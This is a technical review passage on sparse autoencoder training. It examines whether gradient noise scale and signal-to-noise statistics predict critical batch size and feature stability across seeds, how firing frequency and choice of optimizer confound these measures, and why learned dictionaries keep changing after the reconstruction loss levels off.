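Raising the batch size from 100 to 1,000 cuts the steps by more than four-fifths and needs less than twice the data. A further increase to 10,000 cuts the remaining steps by less than half and needs over five times the data. The turning point is the critical batch size, where a run takes twice the minimum number of both steps and examples. The theory predicts that the critical batch size roughly equals the noise scale.

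McCandlish and colleagues estimated the critical batch size separately by fitting this trade-off to training runs. On eight tasks, the noise scale predicted the critical batch size to within about an order of magnitude. The tasks included image classification, language modelling, Atari games, the video game Dota 2 and an image autoencoder, the closest of these to an SAE.

This is a success, because useful batch sizes ranged from tens of thousands for ImageNet photographs to millions for Dota 2. But a statistic that can distinguish ImageNet from Dota 2 can still be too inaccurate to rank two similar runs.

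### Measuring critical batch size directly

Merrill and colleagues tested the noise scale on two much larger language models, OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B (one billion and seven billion parameters). They measured the critical batch size with a method they call branched training. Starting from a checkpoint, they trained several copies of the model on 2 billion more tokens, each with a different batch size. Because OLMo uses Adam, they scaled the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size. They defined the critical batch size as the largest one whose final loss was at most 0.01 higher than that of any smaller batch size.

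By this measure, the critical batch size in both the 1B and 7B models was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each. The noise scale was several orders of magnitude lower, and it changed over training in a similar way to the critical batch size in the 1B model but not in the 7B model. Merrill and colleagues conclude that the noise scale is not a reliable proxy for the critical batch size.

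The branched measurement could also mislead late in training, when a language model's loss probably falls by much less than 0.01 over 2 billion tokens. A branch could then learn too slowly and still pass the test, because its loss would stay within the tolerance of 0.01, which Merrill and colleagues chose arbitrarily.

Their full training runs are stronger evidence. They trained the 1B model on 608 billion tokens, once with batches of 1,024 documents and once with batches of 4,096. The second run took a quarter as many steps and reached a slightly lower loss, 2.596 compared with 2.606. If the noise scale had been 40 documents, only two orders of magnitude below the measured critical batch size, the formula would predict that quadrupling the batch reduces the number of steps needed by about 3%, because batches of 1,024 are already far larger than the noise scale.

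After a final stage in which the learning rate fell to zero, the large-batch run was marginally worse than the small-batch run, at 2.551 compared with 2.549. A third run started with batches of 1,024, doubled them twice as the critical batch size grew, and reached 2.543 with 43% fewer steps than the small-batch run. These differences are small, but none suggests that the useful batch size was nearly as low as the noise scale implied.

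### Which assumptions fail

Merrill and colleagues questioned two assumptions behind the simple noise scale but did not test which one caused the error. The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but language models are usually trained with Adam, which rescales each parameter's step. The simple formula also assumes that the Hessian is a multiple of the identity matrix.

The Hessian assumption alone could produce an error of this size. Suppose the loss curves 100 times as sharply in one direction as in another. The gradients have a mean of 0 and a variance of 99 in the sharp direction, and a mean of 1 and a variance of 1 in the flat one. The simple noise scale is (99 + 1)/1 = 100, while the full version is (100 × 99 + 1)/1 = 9,901, because noise does far more damage in the sharp direction and the simple formula ignores this. If the noise were mostly in the flat direction and the signal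 in the sharp one, the simple version would be too high.

McCandlish and colleagues knew about both problems. They call the Hessian assumption unrealistic, but in their experiments the two versions of the noise scale usually differed only by a small constant factor. They also found the theory helpful with Adam, but got mixed results when they divided the gradients by Adam's running estimate of their size before computing the noise scale.

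This evidence does not include SAEs, but the same two assumptions fail for a whole SAE dictionary trained with Adam. If the activations are held fixed, the second derivative of the squared error with respect to decoder column dᵢ is 2 × (mean of zᵢ²) in every direction. A feature that fires on 1% of tokens therefore has 1,000 times the curvature of an equally strong feature that fires on 0.001%, so the Hessian of the whole decoder is far from a multiple of the identity.

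Adam's rescaling can also change the noise scale. Suppose one feature has a squared mean gradient of 1 and a variance of 10,000, and another has 0.0001 and 0.01. The pair's noise scale, which is their total variance divided by their total squared mean, is about 10,000 because the first feature dominates both totals. Dividing each feature's gradients by their typical size, roughly as Adam does, gives a noise scale of about 200. A noise scale logged for a whole SAE could therefore be far from the SAE's critical batch size, as it was for OLMo.

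The GSNR of a single feature largely avoids both problems. With fixed activations, the curvature within one decoder column is the same in every direction, so it cancels out of the full formula and leaves the inverse of that column's GSNR. Adam's rescaling also cancels for a single parameter, because it scales the squared mean and the variance by the same factor. For a whole column it cancels only approximately, because Adam scales each entry separately. The argument also leaves out the encoder, which changes during training, and the interaction between features that fire together.

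### From networks to features

An error in the absolute value of the noise scale would matter less for deciding which features to trust than for choosing a batch size. We only need to rank the features, and a statistic that is always 1,000 times too low still ranks them correctly. The mismatch in OLMo 7B is more worrying because the noise scale there also failed to track changes in the critical batch size over training.

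These studies all compare whole networks or stages of training, so they are most relevant to predictions about whole SAEs, such as which training setup will give the most reproducible dictionary. Even for those predictions, the generalization results concern the gap between training and test performance, which is very small for an SAE that sees each token only once. They offer no evidence on whether gradients can distinguish a stable feature from an unstable one in the same dictionary. The batch-size results are closer to the learning-speed account of stability, because they concern how much progress each step makes. But they measure the whole network's progress, and an SAE could learn a rare feature slowly without much effect on the total loss.

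The method Jiang and colleagues used to guard against spurious correlations can also be applied to features. Within one dictionary, firing frequency could be a confounder, as depth was among their networks. It directly affects a feature's GSNR, and if it also affects stability, GSNR and stability would be correlated even if the gradients contained no information beyond firing frequency. A fair test would compare features that fire about equally often to see whether those with higher GSNR reappear more reliably under other seeds.

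## Whether gradient signal measures more than how often a feature fires

A short calculation shows how strongly firing frequency affects an SAE feature's GSNR.

Suppose a feature fires with probability p. On the tokens where it fires, one entry of its gradient has mean m and variance s². Over all tokens, including those where the feature is inactive and the gradient is zero, this gives

mean = pm

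mean square = p(m² + s²)

variance = p(m² + s²) − p²m²

Dividing the squared mean by the variance gives

GSNR = p m² / (m² + s² − p m²)

For a rare feature, the last term in the denominator is negligible, so the GSNR is close to p times m²/(m² + s²). The second factor lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on how well the gradients agree when the feature fires. Doubling the frequency therefore roughly doubles the GSNR, even if the gradients agree no better than before.

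Gerasimov and colleagues report mean firing frequencies of 0.0044 for stable features and 0.0018 for unstable ones. With m = s = 1 for both, the GSNR is about 0.0022 for a typical stable feature and 0.0009 for a typical unstable one, so it separates the two groups although their gradients are equally consistent. Even if the unstable feature received an identical gradient every time it fired, its GSNR would reach only 0.0018, which is still below the stable feature's 0.0022.

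Consistency could still matter more than frequency if it varied more across features, but no published study appears to have measured how much it varies in SAEs. If it hardly varies, ranking features by GSNR is the same as ranking them by frequency. Lim and colleagues found that frequency alone ranks a random stable feature above a random unstable one 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

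### Frequency and similarity across seeds

Song and colleagues measured how the similarity of features across seeds changes with how often the features fire. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia 160M for 500 million tokens, paired the features of two runs one-to-one, and grouped the pairs by firing frequency.

| Firings per million tokens | Features | Mean cosine similarity | Spread within the group |
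|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.514 | 0.280 |
| 2.4–54.1 | 2,542 | 0.742 | 0.295 |
| 54.1–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 | 0.209 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 | 0.157 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.964 | 0.087 |

The rarest and the most common features differ greatly in average similarity, but those two groups contain only 160 features. More than 80% of the features are in the third and fourth groups, whose average similarities differ by 0.05, far less than similarities vary within each group. This may be why frequency predicts stability so poorly for individual features.

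Song and colleagues attribute the trend to the dictionary's limited size. In one experiment they generated artificial data from ten groups of 80 true features, with the groups' frequencies following a power law, and trained SAEs with only 80 latents. The number of latents that matched a group was roughly proportional to the group's frequency raised to the power 1.4. If the tenth group is a tenth as common as the first, about 38 latents would match the first group and only one or two would match the tenth. Different runs may then learn different members of the rare group.

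A wider dictionary does not by itself solve this. With 160 latents for 80 equally common true features, the learned features had an average cosine of 0.95 with the true ones, but the average cosine between features from different runs was only 0.77. Several latents could represent the same true feature about equally well, and each run learned a different selection.

### Counting only the tokens where the feature fires

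A fairer candidate than the ordinary GSNR is the firing-conditional GSNR, r = m²/s², which leaves out the tokens where the feature is inactive. It equals 1 for both features in the example above. Training code that already logs the ordinary GSNR, G, and the firing frequency can calculate it from

r = G / (p − G(1 − p))

For a whole decoder column, m² is the squared length of the mean tangent gradient over the tokens where the feature fires, and s² is the total variance of those gradients around the mean.

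Conditional GSNR might capture something that frequency doesn't. If one latent has to represent several rare concepts because the dictionary has too few latents to represent them separately, the tokens for each concept should pull the latent's column in a different direction. The latent would then have a low conditional GSNR even while its column is still changing quickly. This is only a prediction from Song and colleagues' account, and they did not measure gradients.

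Its most obvious weakness is small samples, because the upward bias is 1/n, where n is now the number of times the feature fires rather than the number of tokens. In a sample of a million tokens, this bias is about 0.0002 for a feature that fires on 0.44% of tokens and 0.1 for one that fires on 0.001%. The uncorrected statistic therefore makes rare features look more consistent than common ones, which is the reverse of the original problem.

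Subtracting the expected error helps, especially when the calculation pools a whole column. If the noise were Gaussian and spread evenly over 768 dimensions, ten firings would leave a standard error of only about 0.005 after the correction. Real gradient noise is probably concentrated in fewer directions, which would make the estimate less precise. Lim and colleagues handled the same difficulty in other statistics by excluding features with fewer than 100 firings in 1.31 million tokens. That cutoff, about 76 firings per million tokens, removes many of the least stable features.

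Variation in activation strength also lowers the statistic. Suppose the residual is the same on every token where a feature fires, so that all its gradients point in the same direction. If the activations follow an exponential distribution, their standard deviation equals their mean, so r is only 1. Scaling each gradient to length one before averaging would remove this effect, but it would also give weak activations as much influence as strong ones.

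Like the ordinary GSNR, the conditional version falls to zero as a feature converges. A low value can therefore mean either that a feature never had a clear direction or that it has already converged on one. How soon a feature converges depends on its frequency and on the optimizer.

### Why rare features learn slowly

Many batches contain no example of a rare feature. *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability of this for independent examples as (1 − p)ᴮ, where p is the probability that an example contains the feature and B is the batch size. With p = 0.00001, the feature would be absent from 98% of batches of 2,048 tokens and from 72% of batches of 32,768 tokens, the size Lim and colleagues used.

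Under ordinary gradient descent, the average step for such a feature is proportional to p. Adam partly compensates for this. If the gradient is identical each time the feature fires, its GSNR is about p. The formula Cho and colleagues derived for Adam then gives an average step about √(pB), or 0.14, times its noise-free size.

Because this average depends on the square root of p, a feature 100 times rarer learns about 10 times more slowly with Adam, rather than 100 times. Each appearance moves the column by about 7 times the learning rate in total, and about 90% of that movement happens in later batches, as Adam's average of past gradients fades.

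Rare classes lag even when every step uses the entire dataset and there is no sampling noise, so missing batches are not the main reason for the slowdown. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) found this in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*. They added about 10,000 classes with five images each to MNIST, so that rare classes made up half the data. Gradient descent made almost no progress on that half, while Adam learned both halves. In their simplest model, the error for a class of frequency π after t steps is (1 − απ)ᵗ times its starting value, where α is the learning rate. The mean gradient is small for rare classes even when it is computed exactly.

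Adam's compensation does not distinguish useful rare signals from noise. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on artificial data with common informative inputs, rare informative inputs and rare noisy ones, and compared the networks at the same training loss. Without Adam's division, the rare noisy inputs had the same step multiplier as the common inputs. With the division at its usual strength, their multiplier was about five times higher than that of the common inputs, and their updates grew from 7% to 38% of the size of the common inputs' updates. If SAEs behave similarly, a few accidental tokens may move a rare feature's column a long way.

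### An optimizer that removes the dependence on frequency

In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues prove that updating with the natural gradient instead of the ordinary gradient can make rare and common features learn at the same speed. The natural gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. This matrix measures how much a small change in each parameter alters the probabilities the model assigns to the data. A rare feature's column affects few data points, so its Fisher information is low and the inverse enlarges its step.

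The theorem treats one batch with fixed activations. Let D be the decoder, D* the decoder that fits those activations best, and E the average of zzᵀ. For features that are either on or off, the diagonal of E contains the firing frequencies. The decoder then changes over time as follows, with η as the learning rate:

ordinary gradient: dD/dt = −η(D − D*)E

natural gradient: dD/dt = −η(D − D*)

For a feature that never fires together with others, E reduces to the feature's firing frequency p. Its remaining error falls as e^(−ηpt) with the ordinary gradient and as e^(−ηt) with the natural gradient. For a whole dictionary with highest and lowest firing frequencies p_max and p_min, the slowest direction under the ordinary gradient takes at least p_max/p_min times as long to converge as the fastest. With Adam's normalization held fixed, it takes at least √(p_max/p_min) times as long.

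The cancellation is exact only if the model's expected frequencies and co-occurrences match those in the batch. In real training, the activations also change as the decoder does, so the theorem describes single updates, not whole runs. D* is the same for both rules, so in this simplified setting the optimizer changes how quickly a feature is learned but not the solution it reaches.

Vafaii and colleagues built this rule into BeFOND, a sparse coding model without an encoder. It finds the activations for each input by repeated updates in which overlapping features suppress one another. They tested it on *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. The features' frequencies ranged from 0.0005 to 0.4, so by the theorem the slowest direction is at least 800 times slower than the fastest for ordinary gradients, and at least 28 times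 slower for Adam.

The table shows averages over three seeds. The first results column gives the average cosine similarity between learned and true features, and the second gives F1, which combines missed detections and false alarms, for the rarest quarter of the true features. BatchTopK applies the TopK rule to a whole batch instead of each token. Matching pursuit chooses features one at a time to explain what is left of the input. The mean-field model also refines its activations in steps, but it trains its decoder with Adam.

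| Method | Similarity to true features | F1 on rarest quarter | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.483 | 0.187 | 8,092 |
| BatchTopK | 0.536 | 0.298 | 1,672 |
| Mean-field with Adam | 0.784 | 0.726 | 570 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.813 | 0.824 | 2 |
| BeFOND | 0.898 | 0.952 | fewer than 1 |

Every method had one latent for each true feature, so the dictionaries were large enough to represent them all. The poor results for JumpReLU and BatchTopK on rare features must therefore come from how they infer activations or how they learn. Matching pursuit did well without the natural gradient, so better inference explains some of the difference.

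Vafaii and colleagues also varied the learning rule more directly. BeFOND with natural gradients throughout recovered more after 1,000 updates than either of two versions with ordinary decoder gradients did after 100,000. One of those two kept the natural gradient for inference, so it differed from the full natural-gradient version mainly in the decoder's learning rule, although the researchers tuned each version separately.

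Simpler changes to training also helped. In one run, JumpReLU's F1 on rare features rose from 0.19 to 0.73 when Vafaii and colleagues reset inactive latents towards the unexplained residual, let the learning rate decay and lowered the target number of active features. The true features and the basic optimizer, Adam, stayed the same. A researcher who had logged gradients in the original run could easily have concluded that the rare features were not worth learning.

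Vafaii and colleagues trained dictionaries for the language model Gemma 2 2B on 50 million tokens and scored them with two SAEBench tests. The first measures how accurately a single feature detects a concept. The second, RAVEL, measures whether a researcher can change one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without changing others. With 524,000 latents, BeFOND scored 0.789 on the first test and 0.827 on the second. The best scores among the ordinary SAEs trained on the same data were 0.774 and 0.748. Public JumpReLU SAEs trained on 8 billion tokens scored 0.774 and 0.756.

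The mean-field model with Adam scored only 0.751 and 0.685, which fits the view that the learning rule matters. But that model differs from BeFOND in other ways, and neither test measures rare features separately. When detection could use five features instead of one, BeFOND's advantage in accuracy almost disappeared (0.817 against 0.814). BeFOND also took 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK on the same tokens.

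*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) also reports that a natural-gradient correction improves dictionary learning. The method keeps the usual TopK encoder and changes the decoder's updates, so it could be easier to add to existing SAE training code.

### What a low reading means

The theorem lets us calculate how the optimizer alone changes the GSNR. We assume the two features with frequencies of 0.0044 and 0.0018 never fire together. When a feature fires on a token, its gradient is proportional to the column's remaining error plus noise, so the conditional GSNR is the square of that error divided by the noise variance. We assume this ratio starts at 1 for both features.

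When the common feature has lost 90% of its error, its conditional GSNR is 0.010 and its ordinary GSNR is 0.00004. The table shows the rarer feature at the same moment under three optimizers, again with Adam's normalization held fixed.

| Optimizer | Remaining error | Conditional GSNR | Ordinary GSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 39% | 0.152 | 0.00024 |
| Adam | 23% | 0.053 | 0.00009 |
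| Natural gradient | 10% | 0.010 | 0.00002 |

At the start, the common feature's ordinary GSNR was 2.4 times the rare feature's. At this later point, the rare feature's GSNR is about five times as high as the common feature's with gradient descent and twice as high with Adam. With the natural gradient, the common feature's is still 2.4 times the rare feature's. The two features are equally well defined in every case, so the rankings reflect only how often each feature occurs and how far each has been learned.

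A threshold for trusting a feature would therefore not carry over from one optimizer to another or from an early checkpoint to a late one, and it might not carry over between batch sizes. Zhang and colleagues raised the batch size from 32 to 512 and compared networks at the same training loss. The step multiplier for rare noisy inputs relative to common ones rose from 2.4 to 3.2, while the relative size of their updates fell from 0.33 to 0.21.

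Comparing only features that fire about equally often also removes much of this problem. Under the theorem, isolated features that fire equally often learn at the same speed, so their readings should differ mainly because of their starting errors and noise. Features that often fire together are harder to compare because their speeds also depend on how their activations overlap.

Even within such a group, a high conditional GSNR probably means different things at different stages of training. Early on, it suggests that the gradients from many tokens point in similar directions, which is a sign of stability according to the argument from consistent gradients. Near the end, it suggests that the column is still far from its final direction, which could make a match in another run less likely. The correlation between conditional GSNR and stability could therefore change sign during training, so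 a researcher should choose the measurement step before looking at the stability labels.

Researchers could also test how much of the instability of rare features comes from the optimizer by training several seeds with Adam and the same seeds with a natural-gradient decoder, keeping the encoder and dictionary size unchanged. If slow learning is the cause, rare features should reappear across seeds more often with the natural-gradient decoder. If the dictionary has too little room for them, as Song and colleagues propose, changing the optimizer should make little difference. Vafaii and colleagues trained three seeds of BeFOND but evaluated each one against the true features or on benchmark tasks, and did not compare the seeds with each other.

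## Whether a converged loss means a settled dictionary

On the learning-speed account, unstable features have not finished training. Gradient statistics describe progress on the loss, so they could forecast stability if the dictionary settled at the same time as the loss. Several studies from 2026 suggest that the dictionary keeps changing long after the loss levels off.

A loss with one steep direction and one nearly flat one shows how this can happen. Let

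loss = ½(a² + 0.001b²)

and suppose that one run starts at a = 1, b = 1 and another at a = 1, b = −1. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies a by 0.9 and b by 0.9999 at each step. After 50 steps the loss has fallen by 99.9% in both runs, but b is still 0.995 in one and −0.995 in the other. Halving the original distance between them takes about 6,900 steps, and a plot of the loss would look flat for nearly all of that time.

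### How much data a dictionary needs

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared them with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. They used three language models and four SAE designs: ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka BatchTopK, in which smaller nested parts of the dictionary must also reconstruct the activations. For the smaller runs, they kept a random 1%, 5% or 10% of the activations from each fresh pool of text.

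BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B reconstructed activations almost as well after training on 5 million activations as after 500 million. They recovered between 97.9% and 98.7% of the next-token loss after 5 million, depending on their width and sparsity, and between 98.7% and 99.2% after 500 million.

Individual features took much longer to match. The table shows the share of features with a counterpart in the reference SAE under the strict matching rule, which checks both the encoder and the decoder.

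| Model | SAE | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Pythia 160M | BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |
| Pythia 160M | ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |

ReLU SAEs had more matches than BatchTopK SAEs in every case. Paulo and Belrose found a similar pattern when they compared ReLU and TopK SAEs across seeds.

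The contrast between recovered loss and feature matching is clearest from 25 to 50 million activations. For BatchTopK on Gemma, the share of matched features rose from 17% to 29%, while the average gap to the reference in recovered loss stayed at 0.2 percentage points.

The loss appears to converge early partly because the scale makes small differences in unrecovered loss hard to see. In one of the BatchTopK settings, the SAE trained on 5 million activations scored 0.979 and the reference scored 0.987. These scores look almost equal, but the smaller run failed to recover 2.1% of the loss, about 60% more than the reference's 1.3%.

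An inconsistency in how the runs are described also weakens the comparison as evidence about stability. Ghosh and colleagues say that all the runs had the same number of optimization steps, but also that each activation was used once, in batches of 2,048. These statements conflict, because 5 million activations fill only about 2,400 such batches and 500 million fill about 244,000. If the batch size was fixed, the smaller runs had fewer updates as well as less data, and either difference could explain the missing matches.

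The other weakness is that the runs probably shared their starting weights. Ghosh and colleagues give three example pairs of matched features, and in two of them the feature has the same index in both SAEs. Each dictionary has at least 16,384 features, so independent runs would almost never produce this. One of these pairs had a mean cosine below 0.2. In the small run, the feature responded to the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions, while in the reference it responded to mathematical formatting and LaTeX code.

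A shared start would make the percentages in the table overestimate cross-seed stability. It could also explain why the encoder and decoder agreed on a partner for 67% of Gemma's BatchTopK features after 5 million activations, even though the average cosine of the matched decoder columns was only 0.45. Ghosh and colleagues matched each smaller SAE to a single reference, so the share of features that two full runs would have in common is unknown.

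### Descriptions do not improve steadily with data

More data did not reliably make features easier to describe. The auto-interpretability score of one BatchTopK SAE on Gemma rose from 0.815 to 0.833 and then 0.835 as the budget grew to 50 million, but fell to 0.821 with the full 500 million. One on Qwen3 8B scored 0.854, 0.869, 0.854 and 0.838, lowest with the most data.

Some of these reversals are probably noise. By Chanin's estimate, the drop from 0.835 to 0.821 is too small to be reliable, but the drop from 0.869 to 0.838 is large enough. On average, Gemma's BatchTopK SAEs scored 0.032 higher with 500 million activations than with 5 million, but only 0.003 higher than with 50 million. So descriptions seem to improve early and then level off, as reconstruction does.

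Ghosh and colleagues also report two measures of how precisely a researcher can intervene on a concept, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal. Neither improved steadily with more data, but this is weak evidence because both measures failed several of Chanin's reliability checks at their standard settings.

One property, absorption, clearly got worse. It occurs when other features take over part of a concept that a single feature should represent. On a scale where 1 means no absorption, Gemma's ReLU SAEs scored 0.098 lower on average with 500 million activations than with 5 million.

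### A theorem about when two runs agree

Ghosh and colleagues also prove when an SAE trained on a random part of the data should learn the same dictionary as one trained on all of it. Let R(θ) be the expected loss of an SAE with weights θ, and let R̂(θ) be its average loss on the training sample. The distance between two dictionaries D and D′ with unit-length columns is

d(D, D′) = min ‖D − D′P‖

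where P runs over all reorderings of the columns and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The encoders have a similar distance. One SAE trains on N activations and the other on a fixed fraction of them. As N grows, both distances shrink to zero if four assumptions hold:

- **Common objective:** both runs have the same design and minimize the same expected loss, with the same weighting of the data.
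- **Statistical consistency:** the average loss on each sample approaches the expected loss for all possible weights at once.
- **Optimization consistency:** each run gets ever closer to the lowest loss possible on its own sample.
- **Identifiability:** all weights with the lowest expected loss give the same features up to their order, and features that differ by a fixed distance have a higher loss by some fixed margin.

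The proof is short. Let s be the largest difference between R̂ and R, and let u be the amount by which a run misses the lowest loss on its sample. If θ̂ are the learned weights and θ* the best possible ones, then

R(θ̂) ≤ R̂(θ̂) + s ≤ R̂(θ*) + u + s ≤ R(θ*) + u + 2s

The run's expected loss is therefore within u + 2s of the minimum. By identifiability, any dictionary at least ε away from the best one has an expected loss at least some margin Δ(ε) above the minimum. Once u + 2s is below Δ(ε), each run is within ε of the best dictionary, so the two runs are within 2ε of each other. The argument doesn't depend on the starting weights, so under the same assumptions it also applies to two runs with different seeds.

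How soon the runs agree depends on the margin. In the example with the steep and flat directions, moving b from 0 to 1 raises the loss by 0.0005, so a run whose loss is within 0.0005 of the minimum could have any b between −1 and 1. If several dictionaries tie exactly for the lowest loss, as the two perfect dictionaries did, the margin is zero and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the runs will agree.

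### Which assumptions gradient noise could inform

Researchers can check the first assumption without gradients because it depends on choices they make. Ghosh and colleagues also ran experiments that violate it, replacing random selection with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the activation farthest from those already chosen. With 5 million activations from Gemma, this raised the average length of the activation vectors by 29%. Reconstruction got worse, but auto-interpretability was higher than with random selection in 79% of the matched comparisons. Since a feature's mean gradient is an average over the selected data, its GSNR could also change with the selection.

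Gradient noise is directly relevant to statistical consistency. Take one parameter for which the expected loss has curvature h near its minimum. At a distance δ from the minimum the expected gradient is hδ, and with N examples the average gradient has a sampling error of about ρ/√N, where ρ is the standard deviation of the per-example gradients. The minimum for that sample therefore lies about

ρ / (h√N)

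from the true one. With ρ = 0.1 and a million examples, this is 0.0001 if h is 1, but 0.1 if h is 0.001. Gradient variance and curvature together show how far a fresh sample would move a feature. The GSNR alone does not, because it omits the curvature and is zero at the minimum whatever the variance.

Gradients can also help with optimization consistency, because a nonzero mean gradient shows that a feature has not converged. *Reproducibility in Optimization* (Ahn, Jain and colleagues, 2022) studies how noisy gradients and inexact starting points affect agreement between runs when the loss is convex. A strongly convex loss has only one minimum, so runs can differ only because of noise or because they stop before reaching it. SAE losses are not convex, so two runs can also end at different minima.

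The loss can converge even when the dictionary is not identifiable, meaning that different dictionaries fit equally well. Gradient noise cannot detect this. Curvature might reveal a continuous family of equally good dictionaries, because the loss is flat along it, but it would not reveal equally good dictionaries at separate minima.

### Agreement compared with chance

In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Bright Liu (2026), who is not the Liu of the GSNR paper, tracked stability over much longer training. Bright Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113, in which numbers wrap around after 112. The reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data), but the MMCS between TopK SAEs with different seeds kept climbing for more than 1,000 epochs and approached 0.73.

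To interpret an MMCS, we need to know what two random dictionaries would score. In n dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√n, which is 0.088 for this transformer's 128 dimensions. But MMCS uses each feature's best match, which averages about 0.30 for 2,000 random features in 128 dimensions. Bright Liu derives this baseline from the statistics of the largest of many random cosines, and the predictions were within 0.03% of measured values for 128 to 1,024 dimensions.

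At epoch 20, the loss had already levelled off, but the dictionaries agreed no more than random ones would. The final MMCS was 0.73, or 2.44 times the null, which implies a null of about 0.30. By the same calculation, the null for Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions is below 0.1, so the average cosine of 0.45 that Ghosh and colleagues measured after 5 million activations was well above chance. Shared starting weights may explain some of that difference.

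The gap between 20 and 1,000 epochs should not be applied directly to language models. Arithmetic on two numbers modulo 113 has only 12,769 possible inputs. If the SAE saw one activation per input, 1,000 epochs would be about 13 million activations, far fewer than most SAE training runs use. Those runs also usually use each activation once instead of repeating it.

Bright Liu found the same delay in three Pythia language models, with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. On one layer of the largest, the SAEs had between 1.3 and 10 times as many features as the effective rank of the activations (roughly the number of directions the activations mainly use). At first, the SAEs seemed to be stable only when this ratio was below some threshold. With enough training, the threshold disappeared, and SAEs of every size reached a stability of 4.3 to 4.7 times the null.

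This result suggests that the larger dictionaries of Paulo and Belrose may have shared fewer features partly because they had not finished training. However, equal ratios to the null do not imply equal shares of matched features, and the two studies used different models and measures.

The ratio to the null is also hard to compare between models. Its maximum is 1 divided by the null, or about 3.3 in the arithmetic transformer. With 3,000 random features in 1,024 dimensions, the null is about 0.11, so the ratio could reach 9, and a ratio of 4.5 would mean an MMCS of only 0.50. Pythia can therefore have a higher ratio than the arithmetic transformer but weaker agreement.

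*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar delay for SAEs trained with limited compute on stored activations. Reconstruction appeared to have converged while decoder column similarity was still within 1.5% of the random null. Longer training made the columns more similar, but agreement in when features fire and what they do lagged behind.

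That paper also treats comparisons between pairs of seeds as dependent. Four seeds form six pairs, but each seed belongs to three of them, so one unusual run affects half the comparisons. Treating the six as independent would make a stability estimate look more precise than it is.

### A false peak in stability

Bright Liu also found a case in which MMCS was high for the wrong reason. SAE training code sometimes resamples dead latents, giving them new weights so that they can learn something. With resampling, MMCS jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below that of SAEs trained without resampling. Liu attributes the spike to the training dynamics rather than to anything the SAEs had learned.

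One possible mechanism is that resampling points dead latents at inputs the SAE reconstructs badly. If two runs reconstruct the same inputs badly, resampling will give many of their latents similar directions. If the resampled latents matched perfectly and all the others matched only as well as random ones, at 0.30, an MMCS of 0.888 would require resampling 84% of the dictionary. That share is high but possible, since up to 90% of latents can die in SAEs without measures to prevent it.

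This artifact could easily distort a test of gradient statistics. Latents just resampled toward poorly reconstructed inputs may receive large, consistent gradients, so their GSNR would be high just when they appear stable. The two measures would then be correlated even if neither predicted which features survive. Researchers could avoid this by measuring stability well after the last resampling and checking that it does not fall again.

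### What slow movement would leave in the gradients

A flat loss is a poor reason to stop training if the aim is a reproducible dictionary. The S-shaped curves that Lim and colleagues found on Pythia 70M also suggest that stability can arrive late. But Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of unstable features fell early and then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Unless those features are still moving extremely slowly, something other than too little training keeps them unstable.

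Gradient statistics might be useful during this delay. Close to a minimum, the excess loss shrinks with the square of the remaining distance, but the mean gradient shrinks only in proportion to it. Slow movement along a nearly flat direction might therefore show up in a feature's gradients after it is no longer visible in the loss curve. Neither Ghosh and colleagues nor Bright Liu reports gradients for individual features, so nobody knows how visible this movement would be.

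The signal would be weak. In the example at the start, the mean gradient in the flat direction is 0.001 when b is 1. If the per-example gradients have a standard deviation of 0.1, the GSNR is 0.0001, and the mean reaches three standard errors only after 90,000 examples. Unstable features in Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, and at that rate it would take 50 million tokens to collect 90,000 examples of one feature. A sample of a million tokens at one checkpoint would be too small to detect the signal.

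Saved checkpoints allow a measurement that takes less computation. Under plain gradient descent, the distance a column moves between two checkpoints reflects the sum of all its gradients in between, so it already averages over many steps. Along a nearly flat direction, steady drift grows in proportion to the number of steps, while random jitter grows only with its square root. If a column moves four times as far in four times as many steps, it is drifting. If it moves only twice as far, the movement is mostly noise. With Adam or a changing learning rate, this holds only approximately.

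Such a measurement needs a control, because training moves features even when there is nothing new to learn. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, which accompanies an anonymous paper, describes one for researchers who retrain an SAE at successive checkpoints of a language model's fine-tuning. They also retrain the original SAE in the same way on activations from the unchanged model. Any movement in that run comes from the retraining alone.

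A feature that keeps drifting after the loss levels off may not have settled, so consistent gradients at that stage would count against it. But they would not show whether the feature is moving towards the direction that other seeds will find. To test that, a researcher could save checkpoints from several seeds after the loss levels off and check whether the features that drift most are those whose best match in another seed keeps improving.

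## Whether stable features are also faithful and interpretable

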